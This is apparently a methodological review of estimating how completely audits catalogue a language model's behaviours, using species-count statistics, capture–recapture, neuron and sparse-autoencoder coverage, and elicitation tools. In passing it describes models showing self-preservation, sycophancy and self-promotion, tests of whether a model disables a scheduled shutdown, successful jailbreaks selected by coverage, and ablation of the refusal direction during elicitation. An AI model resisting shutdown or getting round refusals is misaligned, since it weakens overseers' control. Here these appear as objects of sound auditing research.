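Forecasting how the curve will continue is an old problem. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, traces it to the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would bring. The standard answer is the Good–Toulmin formula. Suppose behaviour $i$ turns up $\lambda_i$ times on average in the first $n$ finds, and the search continues for another $rn$. The chance that the behaviour is absent from the first part and present in the second is

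$$e^{-\lambda_i}\left(1-e^{-r\lambda_i}\right) = e^{-\lambda_i}\left(r\lambda_i - \frac{(r\lambda_i)^2}{2!} + \frac{(r\lambda_i)^3}{3!} - \cdots\right).$$

Since $e^{-\lambda_i}\lambda_i^k/k!$ is the chance of finding the behaviour exactly $k$ times in the first part, adding up over all behaviours turns these terms into the expected numbers of behaviours found once, twice, three times and so on. The forecast number of new behaviours is

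$$U(r) = r f_1 - r^2 f_2 + r^3 f_3 - \cdots.$$

To apply the formula to the example, we assume that of the other 12 behaviours, three have turned up three times, two four times, and the remaining seven 11, 13, 17, 20, 25, 31 and 42 times. For another 100 finds, $r = 0.5$ and the formula gives $6 - 1.5 + 0.375 - 0.125$, or about five new behaviours. For another 400 finds, $r = 2$ and the most common behaviour alone contributes $-2^{42}$, which brings the forecast to about minus 4.4 trillion new behaviours.

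The formula fails in this way whenever $r$ is much above 1, because the powers of $r$ magnify small chance differences in the counts. The forecast above would become hugely positive if the most common behaviour had appeared 43 times. Smoothed versions of the formula give the later terms less weight, which makes the forecast more stable but adds bias. Mathematicians have also proved that, without further assumptions, the largest $r$ for which any method can forecast reliably grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so going from 200 finds to 40,000 roughly doubles it.

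The reason is easy to see in the case of the thousand rare behaviours. A sample of 200 finds contains almost no information about whether the tail consists of 12 behaviours or a thousand, and a forecast for 20,000 more finds depends heavily on which it is. Researchers who want to look that far ahead have to assume something about the tail. One common assumption is a power law, under which the number of new behaviours is approximately

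$$S\left((1+r)^{\alpha}-1\right),$$

and Eriksson recommends estimating $\alpha$ as $f_1/S$. This is 0.4 in the example, so ten times as many finds would bring the catalogue from 30 behaviours to about 75. That forecast is only as good as the power law.

### From computer programs to language models

Software testers adopted these methods before researchers applied them to language models. A fuzzer looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a trapped animal and each path through the program's code as a species. The tester can then estimate how many paths remain unfound and the chance that the next input will reach a new one. If the fuzzer has found no bugs, the chance that the next input will reveal one is no higher than this, because an input that reveals a new bug does something new. Böhme ran a popular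 fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as testing went on.

However, the ordinary Good–Turing estimate can be badly wrong because one input can run many parts of a program at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a hypothetical program whose first run covers 23 pieces of code. All 23 are singletons at that point, so $f_1/n$ is 23, which is impossible for a probability. After 99 runs the estimate has fallen to 0.04, but the hundredth run enters a part of the program with very long paths, and the estimate jumps to 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. Only three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate becomes 0.03. On real programs, the corrected method's median error was about a fifth of the ordinary estimate's.

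Audits of language models need the same correction, since a long conversation can contain several behaviours. Suppose 100 transcripts contain 20 singletons, 15 of them in one strange conversation and the other five in separate ones. The usual formula gives an unseen mass of 20%, but only six transcripts contain a singleton, so the estimated chance that the next transcript will contain a new behaviour is 6%.

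In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all situations that appear fewer than $\tau$ times in a sample. They require more than one appearance because, they argue, a system needs several examples of a situation to handle it reliably. The same reasoning applies well to behaviours, since a single transcript rarely shows the conditions under which a behaviour occurs. Pal and colleagues report that in data from motion sensors and hospital records, about 95% of the probability belonged to situations seen fewer than five times.

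They present the measure as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated their results from plain sample frequencies, which give unseen situations a probability of zero. In the 200-find example with $\tau = 3$, plain frequencies give $(12 + 6\times 2)/200$, or 12%. The general Good–Turing rule assigns a total probability of $(k+1)f_{k+1}/n$ to the behaviours found exactly $k$ times, which gives

$$\frac{f_1 + 2f_2 + 3f_3}{n} = \frac{12+12+9}{200} = 16.5\%.$$

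The result also depends on how finely situations are divided, as it does for behaviours. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the description increased the number of situations from 14 to 78.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed Good–Toulmin forecast to estimate how many mathematical theorems language models can name. They asked each model for 20 theorems, 30,000 times. A program looked up every answer on Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, discarded invented theorems, and counted two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. GPT-4o named 702 theorems and GPT-3.5 named 868. But GPT-4o's answers contained relatively more rare theorems, so its estimated total was higher (1,189, against 1,064 for GPT-3.5). By these estimates, the requests had found 59% of the theorems GPT-4o can name and 82% of those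 GPT-3.5 can name.

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the data and forecasting what it contained. The forecasts were accurate up to three times the size of the visible sample. Their published totals, however, are forecasts for 100 times the sample, where nobody has checked the method's accuracy and the formula may largely determine the answer. If a model never gave the same answer twice, the data would put no upper limit on its knowledge, but one of the settings they tried, which uses counts up to $f_8$, would still give an estimate that the model had revealed 11.6% of its knowledge. In a test on biomedical questions, the published estimates of this percentage were between 10% and 15% for all nine models.

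Clearer instructions, and asking for 20 theorems at a time instead of 10, raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. The method therefore estimates how many theorems a model would eventually name in response to a particular prompt, which may be fewer than it has learned. An estimate of behaviours would have the same limitation.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a single question can have. The aim is to detect guessing, since an unsure model tends to give answers with many different meanings. A sample of ten answers usually misses some of them. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, correcting for the missing meanings brought estimates of the model's uncertainty closer to a reference value from 100 answers.

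A limited search found no study that applies these estimators to a catalogue of model behaviours. The nearest work seems to be an estimate of how complete a language-model security audit was, which treated several ways of auditing as separate samples. Theorems are easier to count than behaviours because each has a name and a web page, which make it clear whether two answers are the same. Li and colleagues limit their method to knowledge that people can clearly define and count, but there is no technical obstacle to trying it on behaviours. An audit would mainly need to record how often it found each behaviour, whereas many catalogues list each behaviour once and discard the repeats.

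### Estimating from the overlap between two searches

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches instead of the number of singletons. Suppose method A finds 20 behaviours, method B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B found 10 of A's 20 behaviours, or half. If B is equally good at finding the behaviours that A missed, its 15 finds are also about half of the total, so the total is about 30:

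$$\hat N = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

The two methods together found 25 different behaviours, so about five remain unfound, and count coverage is about 83%. This calculation doesn't use how many times each method found each behaviour, so it works on catalogues that keep only one entry per behaviour.

The weak point is the assumption that A's finds are a fair sample for testing B, because some behaviours are easier than others for every method to find. Suppose a model has 20 easy behaviours, which each method finds with a probability of 80%, and 40 hard ones, which each finds with a probability of 10%. Each method then finds 20 behaviours on average, and about 13.2 of them are shared. The formula gives $20\times 20/13.2$, or about 30 behaviours, when there are 60. The researchers would estimate their combined coverage at 88%, although the true figure is 45%. Behaviours that neither method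 can find have no effect on the estimate.

Automated auditors probably miss many of the same behaviours. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so auditors that run on these models may overlook the same behaviour. They may also start from the same familiar concerns, such as flattery and self-preservation. Agreement between them would then make a catalogue look more complete than it is.

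The estimate can also be too high. If method A tests ordinary chat and method B tests coding agents, they may find 20 and 15 behaviours with only two in common, and the formula gives a total of 150. The overlap may be small only because the methods searched different parts of the repertoire.

Colwell and colleagues' wasp data show what methods with different blind spots can add. Fifteen traps caught 388 species, another 15 caught 576, and rearing wasps from parasitised caterpillars yielded 889. About three quarters of all the species turned up in only one of these three sources. The first 15 traps caught about 16% of the estimated minimum of 2,394 species, and running them for longer might never have reached some of the species that came from caterpillars. Even with three sources, the answer depends on which estimate researchers choose. The 95% confidence interval for the minimum was 2,221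 to 2,604 species, while the estimate of the actual total was 3,405 (2,493 to 5,088).

With three or more searches, researchers can model some dependence between pairs of searches. But the data can never test every assumption about dependence, as Theodoro (2026) explains in a review of the method in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. The estimates can also be too uncertain to be useful. Theodoro cites a study that used several language-model judges to count mislabelled data. The method's intervals were valid, but so wide that simply counting the errors the judges had found worked at least as well.

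In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how many features sparse autoencoders share when they are trained on the same model and data and differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. In dictionaries with about 131,000 entries, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Anyone who looks for behaviour-related features with a single autoencoder would therefore find a substantially different set with another seed.

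If we treat the two dictionaries as two searches, capture–recapture gives a total of about $131{,}000/0.3$, or 437,000 features. I wouldn't put much weight on this number, because capture–recapture assumes that both searches draw from one fixed list. With feature splitting, one dictionary may have a broad feature where the other has several narrow ones, and these would count as different features although neither dictionary is missing anything. Each dictionary is also limited to 131,000 entries, however many features there are to find. The low overlap is good evidence that a single seed is not enough, but we can't use it to estimate how many features the model has, let alone how many behaviours.

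### When the assumptions fail

The formulas rest on four assumptions, all of which an ordinary audit can break: that finds are independent draws, that each behaviour keeps the same frequency throughout the search, that judges sort the finds correctly, and that the model has a finite number of behaviours.

Independence fails when one find leads to the next. A good auditor who sees something odd will try to reproduce it, which turns singletons into repeats. If the auditor in the 200-find example reproduced each of the 12 singletons once, no singletons would be left, and estimated mass and count coverage would both be 100%, even though the auditor had found no new behaviours. Telling an auditor to avoid anything already in the catalogue has the opposite effect. Every find is then a singleton, and the Good–Turing estimate of mass coverage is zero. McCabe and colleagues faced a similar problem,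 because the estimated number of meanings is undefined when every answer is different. In that case, they switch to a measure based on how similar the answers are.

Frequencies change when the auditor adapts its prompts to earlier results. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to propose criteria that predict which stories, proofs or programs people prefer. Each round took the earlier ones into account, so, as they point out, their Good–Turing estimate describes only how the last round generated proposals. Likewise, a low unseen mass in the last round of an audit could mean that the auditor had become stuck on one subject.

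Spangher and colleagues also estimate how much the undiscovered criteria could be worth. If the last round improved predictions by $G$ and the unseen mass is $\mu$, they put the value of everything still missing at no more than

$$G\cdot\frac{\mu}{1-\mu},$$

plus an allowance for a few rare but valuable criteria. With $G = 2$ percentage points and $\mu = 0.2$, for instance, the first part is half a point. Something similar might help to estimate severity-weighted coverage. However, the formula assumes that searches generally find the most valuable items first, and for harmful behaviour this is doubtful. A model's worst behaviour may also be one of its rarest, so the allowance for exceptions would have to be large.

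Adaptive search doesn't always make the estimates unreliable. The fuzzer in Böhme's experiments built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new code, and the estimates still improved with more testing. But a fuzzer can run a program millions of times, so any one lucky input has little effect on the estimate. One lucky conversation can have a larger effect when an auditor holds only a few hundred.

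Researchers can avoid the problem for mass coverage by testing the finished catalogue on a fresh random sample of conversations. If judges recognise 200 behaviours in the sample and 188 of them are already in the catalogue, mass coverage is about 94%, with a 95% interval from roughly 90% to 97%. This works however adaptive the original search was, because the fresh sample played no part in it. The judges must notice behaviours that are not in the catalogue, and the result applies only to the kind of conversation sampled. Behaviours that never occur in the sample need different methods, even if researchers know exactly what to look for.

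Sorting errors matter most when they affect singletons, because Chao1 squares the number of singletons and divides by the number of behaviours found twice, which is usually small. The table below shows how a few changes to the 200-find example affect the results.

| Change | Behaviours found | Found once | Found twice | Mass coverage | Total, at least | Count coverage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
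| None | 30 | 12 | 6 | 94% | 42 | 71% |
| Six singletons are really cases of common behaviours | 24 | 6 | 6 | 97% | 27 | 89% |
| The auditor reproduces every singleton once | 30 | 0 | 18 | 100% | 30 | 100% |
| The judge splits each behaviour found twice into two | 36 | 24 | 0 | 88% | 312 | 12% |

The last row uses the corrected version of Chao1 because no behaviour was found exactly twice. The judge made only six mistakes in that row, each time describing two cases of the same behaviour in different words, yet the estimated total rose from 42 to 312. Mass coverage changed by only six points, which is a good reason to trust it more than the estimated total.

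Biologists have the same trouble with less ambiguous material. According to Colwell and colleagues, DNA barcodes matched experts' identifications by appearance in 89% of cases, and most of the errors merged two species into one. They also cite two estimates of the number of tree species in the world, which differ only in how they treat species recorded in a single place. Some of these records are probably misspellings or misidentifications. The estimate is 73,274 with a correction for these errors and 89,147 without it.

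Schmitz and Rahmann note that researchers who study microbes by their DNA often delete all singletons, because most are sequencing errors. Doing the same with behaviours would make any search look complete and remove the rare behaviours that auditors most want to find. With 12 singletons, it is more sensible for a person to read the transcripts and check whether each behaviour is real and whether it belongs with another entry. This takes little time and corrects the errors that affect the estimates most.

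The repertoire may also have no useful limit, since researchers who describe behaviours narrowly enough can keep finding new ones for as long as they search. Good–Turing still works, because it estimates a share of occurrences and doesn't require a finite number of behaviours. Chao1 always gives a finite estimate, but it keeps rising as the search goes on.

Researchers can look for this by tracking the proportion of singletons in the catalogue. In a finite repertoire, that proportion eventually falls towards zero as the search finds every behaviour again. Corbet noticed that it stayed about the same as his butterfly collection grew, as a power law predicts. If it stayed at 40% in the example, a search with 2,000 finds would have a catalogue of about 75 behaviours, well above the minimum of 42 estimated from the first 200 finds. The 71% would then have been only a loose upper limit, and count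 coverage of all the behaviours a model could ever show would have no stable value to estimate.

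## Using activity inside the model as a stand-in for coverage

Researchers with access to a model's weights can list its neurons, or the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and calculate exactly what share of them a set of test prompts activates. Because the total is known, they don't have to estimate it from singletons or overlaps, as they would for behaviours, which nobody can list in full. This share is only useful as a measure of behavioural coverage if new activity inside the model tends to mean new behaviour, and the evidence for that is mixed.

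### Neuron coverage

A neuron is a unit in the network that outputs one number, its activation. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose activation passes a threshold $t$ on at least one test input:

$$\text{NC}_t(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of tests, and $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has four neurons and receives three prompts:

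| Prompt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rate my poem" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Rate my essay" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "Find me a source" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first prompt activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50%. The second activates the same two and adds nothing. The third activates neuron 2, which brings coverage to 75%. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold, and the same three prompts give 100% at a threshold of 0.1 and 25% at 0.75.

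*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same lines on every input. Neuron coverage varies much more with the input. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. It was natural to hope that images activating the remaining neurons would also expose new errors.

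*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on eight networks that recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. The researchers took two standard attacks, which slightly change an image until the network gets it wrong, and added a term that raised neuron coverage by spreading activity more evenly across each layer. They then compared coverage with the attacks' success across 2,095 test sets. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. The researchers warn against making high coverage the goal, because a program can raise it in ways that don't help find errors, though they don't call the measure useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022)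 cites a similar result from Yan and colleagues, whose coverage-guided method found defects less effectively than one that followed the network's gradients.

A measure called Neural Coverage avoids the threshold by using the variance of each neuron's activations and the covariance between neurons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the order of the tests matters. Starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum,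 so it can't be turned into a percentage and lacks the known denominator that made internal coverage attractive.

### Neuron measures on language models

Most of this work used image networks, but *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven neuron measures on language models ranging from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA, with 7 billion. Some of the measures count the neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold. Others divide each neuron's usual activation range into sections and count the sections reached, or count the neurons that go outside that range.

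The main experiment added 5,000 slightly altered copies to 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. In one version the alterations left the model's answer unchanged, and in the other they made it wrong. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question had no effect on the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. If coverage tracked errors, the second version should have raised it much more. On average, the errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless typos, so nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new. For models of the type used in chatbots, the measure that counts neurons outside their usual range rose by 21.6 percentage points with harmless typos and 22.1 with errors.

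With a threshold as low as 0.25, the original 5,000 texts already activated nearly all of BERT's neurons, so other texts could hardly raise coverage, even if they made the model behave in new ways.

The measures were better at comparing test sets. Ren and colleagues made one set of varied texts and two others from altered copies of a small sample. The measures ranked the three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. When the sets differed in size and number of text categories, the measures ranked them as expected in 30 of 33. The first test follows the design used to evaluate Neural Coverage, which Kim and colleagues criticise for assuming that a more varied set must have higher coverage. The results are therefore good evidence that neuron measures track variety in the inputs, which is not quite the same as coverage.

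Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. Their program altered texts at random, kept those that raised coverage, and altered them again. An unguided search of 10,000 altered texts found 1,589 that made the model change its answer. With plain neuron coverage as the guide, the search found 1,604, a difference that could easily be chance. With three measures combined, it found 2,045, which is 29% more errors than the unguided search found with the same number of tests. Ren and colleagues describe the gain as slight, but it would be useful to an auditor unless most of the errors were repeats of the same few mistakes.

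### Counting only the activity related to safety

One reason neuron measures respond to harmless novelty is that they treat all neurons alike, including the many that have nothing to do with what researchers are testing. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, count only activity related to safety. They first give the model 100 harmful prompts and record its activations in the middle layers. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. On Vicuna, for instance, one direction was strongest for prompts about deception and another for prompts about weapons. If a new prompt $x$ has activations $h(x)$, its score on direction $v_j$ is

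$$f_j(x) = v_j^{T}\,(h(x) - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over the 100 harmful prompts. The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of the 64 directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. Another is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions that some prompt activates together.

Wei and colleagues compared these measures with five neuron measures on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, using versions with about 7 billion parameters each. They started with a set of harmful requests from either SorryBench or ORBench and added various kinds of prompt. A good measure of safety testing should rise when they add successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and barely change when they add harmless prompts or rewordings. The table shows the average change in coverage.

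| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Rewordings of existing requests | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron measures more than successful jailbreaks did. This increase came mostly from more detailed measures, such as the number of different combinations of highly active neurons. Almost none came from plain neuron coverage, which was already about 99% or higher before the prompts were added.

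RACC also helped Wei and colleagues choose tests. They started with a pool in which 70% of the jailbreak attempts failed, and selected half the prompts by how much each batch added to coverage. Prompts selected using RACC's combined measures yielded 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, from 37 or 38 categories of harm. Those selected using neuron measures yielded 89 from 33 categories.

The denominator is known here only because the researchers chose it, deriving 64 directions from prompts they already considered harmful. When they derived the directions from two categories of harm and tested prompts from two others, coverage was 25% lower than for prompts from the original categories. They intended this, since RACC is meant to measure testing for particular harms. But if the 100 prompts leave out some kind of harm, tests for it may barely affect the score, so RACC has the same weakness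 as a fixed list of categories.

### Coverage of sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders offer a broader list of units, and each feature usually has a short description written by a language model. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used such features to look for gaps in ten standard benchmarks. For each test item $i$, they averaged the activation of feature $c$ over the item's tokens to get $s_{c,i}$. The coverage of that feature in benchmark $b$ is its total activation divided by the average total for all $K$ features:

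$$\chi_{b,c} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i \in b} s_{c',i}}.$$

A value of 1 means the benchmark activates the feature as much as the average benchmark does, and a value near 0 means the feature is missing.

With features from Llama 3.1 8B, nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts. Together, the ten missed only 314 concepts, or about 1%. The missing concepts included the assistant explaining its limitations and why it needs more information, while English football was among the concepts with the highest coverage. Some benchmarks had gaps in their own subject. For example, AGIEval, a test of reasoning, had nothing that activated a feature for the objective assessment of evidence.

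Bohacek and colleagues also calculated the model's score on each concept, giving more weight to test items that strongly activated that concept. Some of the lowest scores were for politely refusing requests and keeping professional boundaries, which agrees with earlier findings that models tend to be sycophantic. The scores hardly changed when the researchers repeatedly removed a random 20% of the test items, and an autoencoder for a different model, Gemma 2 2B, gave broadly similar themes. These checks support using the method to describe benchmarks, but they don't test whether filling the gaps would uncover unknown behaviours.

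The 1% figure is also a reason for caution. By a simple count of features, these ten benchmarks cover about 99% of what the autoencoder can represent, but they consist largely of mathematics, logic, factual questions and tests for social bias. A model could have many odd habits in long conversations, or when using tools, that such questions would never bring out.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use missing features to decide what training data to create. They take a large reference collection for a task, such as detecting toxic requests, and have a language model pick out the relevant features. In their work on toxicity, a feature for questions about burglary counted as relevant, while one that responded to the word "According" did not. If $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of relevant features that the reference collection activates and $F_{\text{data}}$ is the set that the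 training data activates, then

$$\text{feature activation coverage} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}.$$

For each missing feature, a model writes candidate texts from the feature's description. The researchers then show the model one candidate that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, ask for more texts, and keep only those that pass a threshold.

On toxicity detection, coverage correlated at 0.95 with the trained model's performance, and covering more features helped more than writing extra examples for the same ones. In a separate test of following instructions, 2,000 generated examples worked about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method. These results are good evidence that missing features can be used to identify useful training examples. They are weaker evidence about finding behaviours, because a set of examples can teach a model a task without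 showing what else the model does. Coverage also leaves out any feature that the reference collection never activates, so 100% coverage means only that the data covers the features found in that collection. Li and colleagues add that features from a single layer may not capture complex reasoning that depends on several layers.

### When activity and behaviour come apart

Internal coverage is an unreliable stand-in for behavioural coverage because a test can bring out a new behaviour without activating any new units, or activate new units without bringing out a new behaviour.

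A new behaviour can come from a new combination of previously activated units. In the four-neuron example, suppose a user asks for feedback on an essay and a source to support it, and the model invents a citation that praises the essay. This might activate neurons 1, 2 and 3 together for the first time. Neuron coverage would stay at 75%, because earlier prompts had already activated each of them.

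Counting pairs, as RACC does, would detect this change. The first three prompts activated one of the six possible pairs, and the new prompt activates two more. But some behaviours may depend on three or more units, and the number of combinations grows quickly. RACC's 64 directions form 41,664 triples, and a dictionary of 131,000 features has more than eight billion pairs. Ren and colleagues left out measures that count such combinations of neurons because computing them would have been impractical. New pairs don't guarantee new behaviour either. The ORBench prompt that added most to RACC's pair coverage on Vicuna was an ordinary-looking question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions at once, which form 276 pairs.

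Random sampling can also change a model's behaviour without any new activity in the units being counted. RACC and the method from Bohacek and colleagues both use activations from the prompt, which are the same however the model replies. Larsen's request for copyrighted material, which drew replies ranging from refusal to full compliance, would get the same coverage every time. Measuring activations during the reply as well would help, but researchers would then need many replies to each prompt.

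The opposite failure, where new activity reveals no new behaviour, is easier to produce. Suppose a model flatters everyone who shows it their work. A tester who asks about a poem, a garden, a boat and a tax return will probably activate many new features, one group for each subject, but find the same flattery every time. The harmless prompts in Wei and colleagues' experiment and the typos in Ren and colleagues' similarly raised neuron measures a lot without producing the failures the researchers were looking for.

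The denominator isn't entirely fixed, because an autoencoder's features depend on its size and random seed. The measure also leaves out any features the autoencoder didn't learn.

### What internal coverage can do

Internal coverage is most useful for comparing test sets. If two teams each write 1,000 prompts for the same model, a large difference in feature coverage suggests that the set with higher coverage is more varied. The comparison should use the same units, threshold and number of prompts. If the threshold is so low that everything counts as active, it will hide the difference. A safety audit can reasonably count only relevant features, as long as the researchers publish how they chose them.

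Activity inside the model can also suggest where to search next. After an audit, researchers could list the features that none of their prompts activated, read the features' descriptions, and write new prompts for those that seem relevant. If a feature for explaining the assistant's limitations had stayed inactive, they might ask the model to do things it can't do and see whether it admits this. Judges would still have to read the replies, and only behaviours they confirmed would go into the catalogue.

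A high feature coverage score doesn't show that a catalogue is nearly complete, because nobody has established how feature coverage relates to the share of behaviours found. Test models with implanted behaviours would be a good place to measure this. Researchers could run many prompt sets of the same size on them, calculate each set's feature coverage, and check whether the sets with higher coverage also reveal more of the implanted behaviours.

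## The coverage of searches for named behaviours

A supervised search starts from a list of named behaviours and looks for each of them in turn. Its count coverage depends on how much of the repertoire is on the list and how many of the listed behaviours it finds. If $R$ is the repertoire, $L$ is the set of listed behaviours that the model really has, and $F$ is the set of those that the search finds, then

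$$C_{\text{count}} = \frac{|L|}{|R|} \times \frac{|F|}{|L|}.$$

Suppose a model has 50 behaviours, 20 of them are on the list, and the search finds 90% of those. It finds 18 of the 50, so count coverage is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. A perfect search of the same list would reach only 40%. If the list included ten more of the model's behaviours and the search still found 90% of those listed, coverage would be 54%.

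With a fixed number of tests, a longer list leaves fewer for each behaviour. Suppose researchers can run 20,000 conversations in total, and each behaviour appears in 0.23% of the conversations designed to bring it out.

| Entries on the list | Entries the model really has | Conversations per entry | Chance of finding each | Expected finds | Count coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 90% | 18 | 36% |
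| 40 | 40 | 500 | 68% | 27.4 | 55% |
| 40 | 25 | 500 | 68% | 17.1 | 34% |

Doubling the list helps a lot if the model has all the added behaviours. If it has only five of the 20, the longer list does slightly worse than the short one.

### From a name to a rate

Researchers first name a behaviour and define it with a rubric (written rules for labelling responses) or with contrasting examples. They then look for prompts or internal directions that produce it, have a judge label the responses, and estimate how often the behaviour occurs. The named behaviour is usually a stand-in for something broader, as *toward a public science of model behavior* points out. For instance, researchers who worry that a model might resist human control may test whether it disables a scheduled shutdown.

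Bloom, an open-source tool (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), automates most of this. The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, if possible, example transcripts. One model works out how the behaviour might arise, then writes scenarios, each with a situation, a user and instructions for the model under test. Another model plays the user and simulates any tools while the tested model responds. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

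Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure four behaviours in 16 models, including self-preservation and going along with users' delusions. They also tested it on ten implanted quirks, and for nine of them it measured clearly higher rates in the altered model than in the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, which had also caused trouble for Anthropic's earlier evaluation agent. When Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary Claude model really did promote itself about as often as the altered one.

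The chance of finding a listed behaviour depends heavily on which model runs the conversations. One quirk made a model grow more excited as a conversation went on. The altered model's score differed from the ordinary model's by about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but by only about one when GPT-5 did. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the information given to the auditor can also matter. Some of the auditors in that study could read real transcripts of the tested model with and without the behaviour.

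An elicitation rate is measured on scenarios written to bring out the behaviour, so it doesn't show how often users will meet it. A rate of zero is also weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. If a behaviour appears in one such conversation in 1,000, there is about a 74% chance that it will appear in none of the 300. Some methods estimate small rates in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) repeatedly raises the severity that a response must reach, so that about a tenth of the cases pass each time. Three such stages correspond to a rate of about one in 1,000. The method needs a score for how close a response comes to the behaviour, which is hard to define for something like a sudden change of language.

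### Persona vectors

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a direction that produces the behaviour. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, extending the averaging method for making steering vectors so that a researcher only has to describe a trait instead of collecting the pairs of texts.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, use a version of this recipe. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one asking for the behaviour and one asking the model to avoid it, along with some everyday questions. The model under test answers every question under every instruction. The researchers discard incoherent answers and those that didn't follow the instruction. If $A^+$ is the set of remaining answers that show the behaviour, $A^-$ is the set of those that don't, and $\bar z_b(y)$ is the average activation after layer $b$ over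 the tokens of answer $y$, the vector is

$$v_b = \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in A^+} \bar z_b(y) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in A^-} \bar z_b(y).$$

They then add $\gamma v_b$ to the activations, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Models often refuse to demonstrate bad behaviour, which would leave few examples in $A^+$, so for one set of vectors the researchers weaken the direction associated with refusal while collecting examples.

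Xun and colleagues needed many natural examples to see whether behaviour produced in this way resembles the model's own. They drew 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and searched them for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They tested each method on 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, in which the behaviour's natural rate ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

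Steering often produced something different from the natural behaviour. When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the unsteered model rarely used a swear word, and when it did, the explanation was otherwise normal. A reply from the steered model contained the same word in a string of nonsense syllables. A judge who checked only for the word would count both replies, although the second is little evidence of what the model does without steering. Steering did better in two tests on a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, where it beat a plain instruction to show the behaviour.

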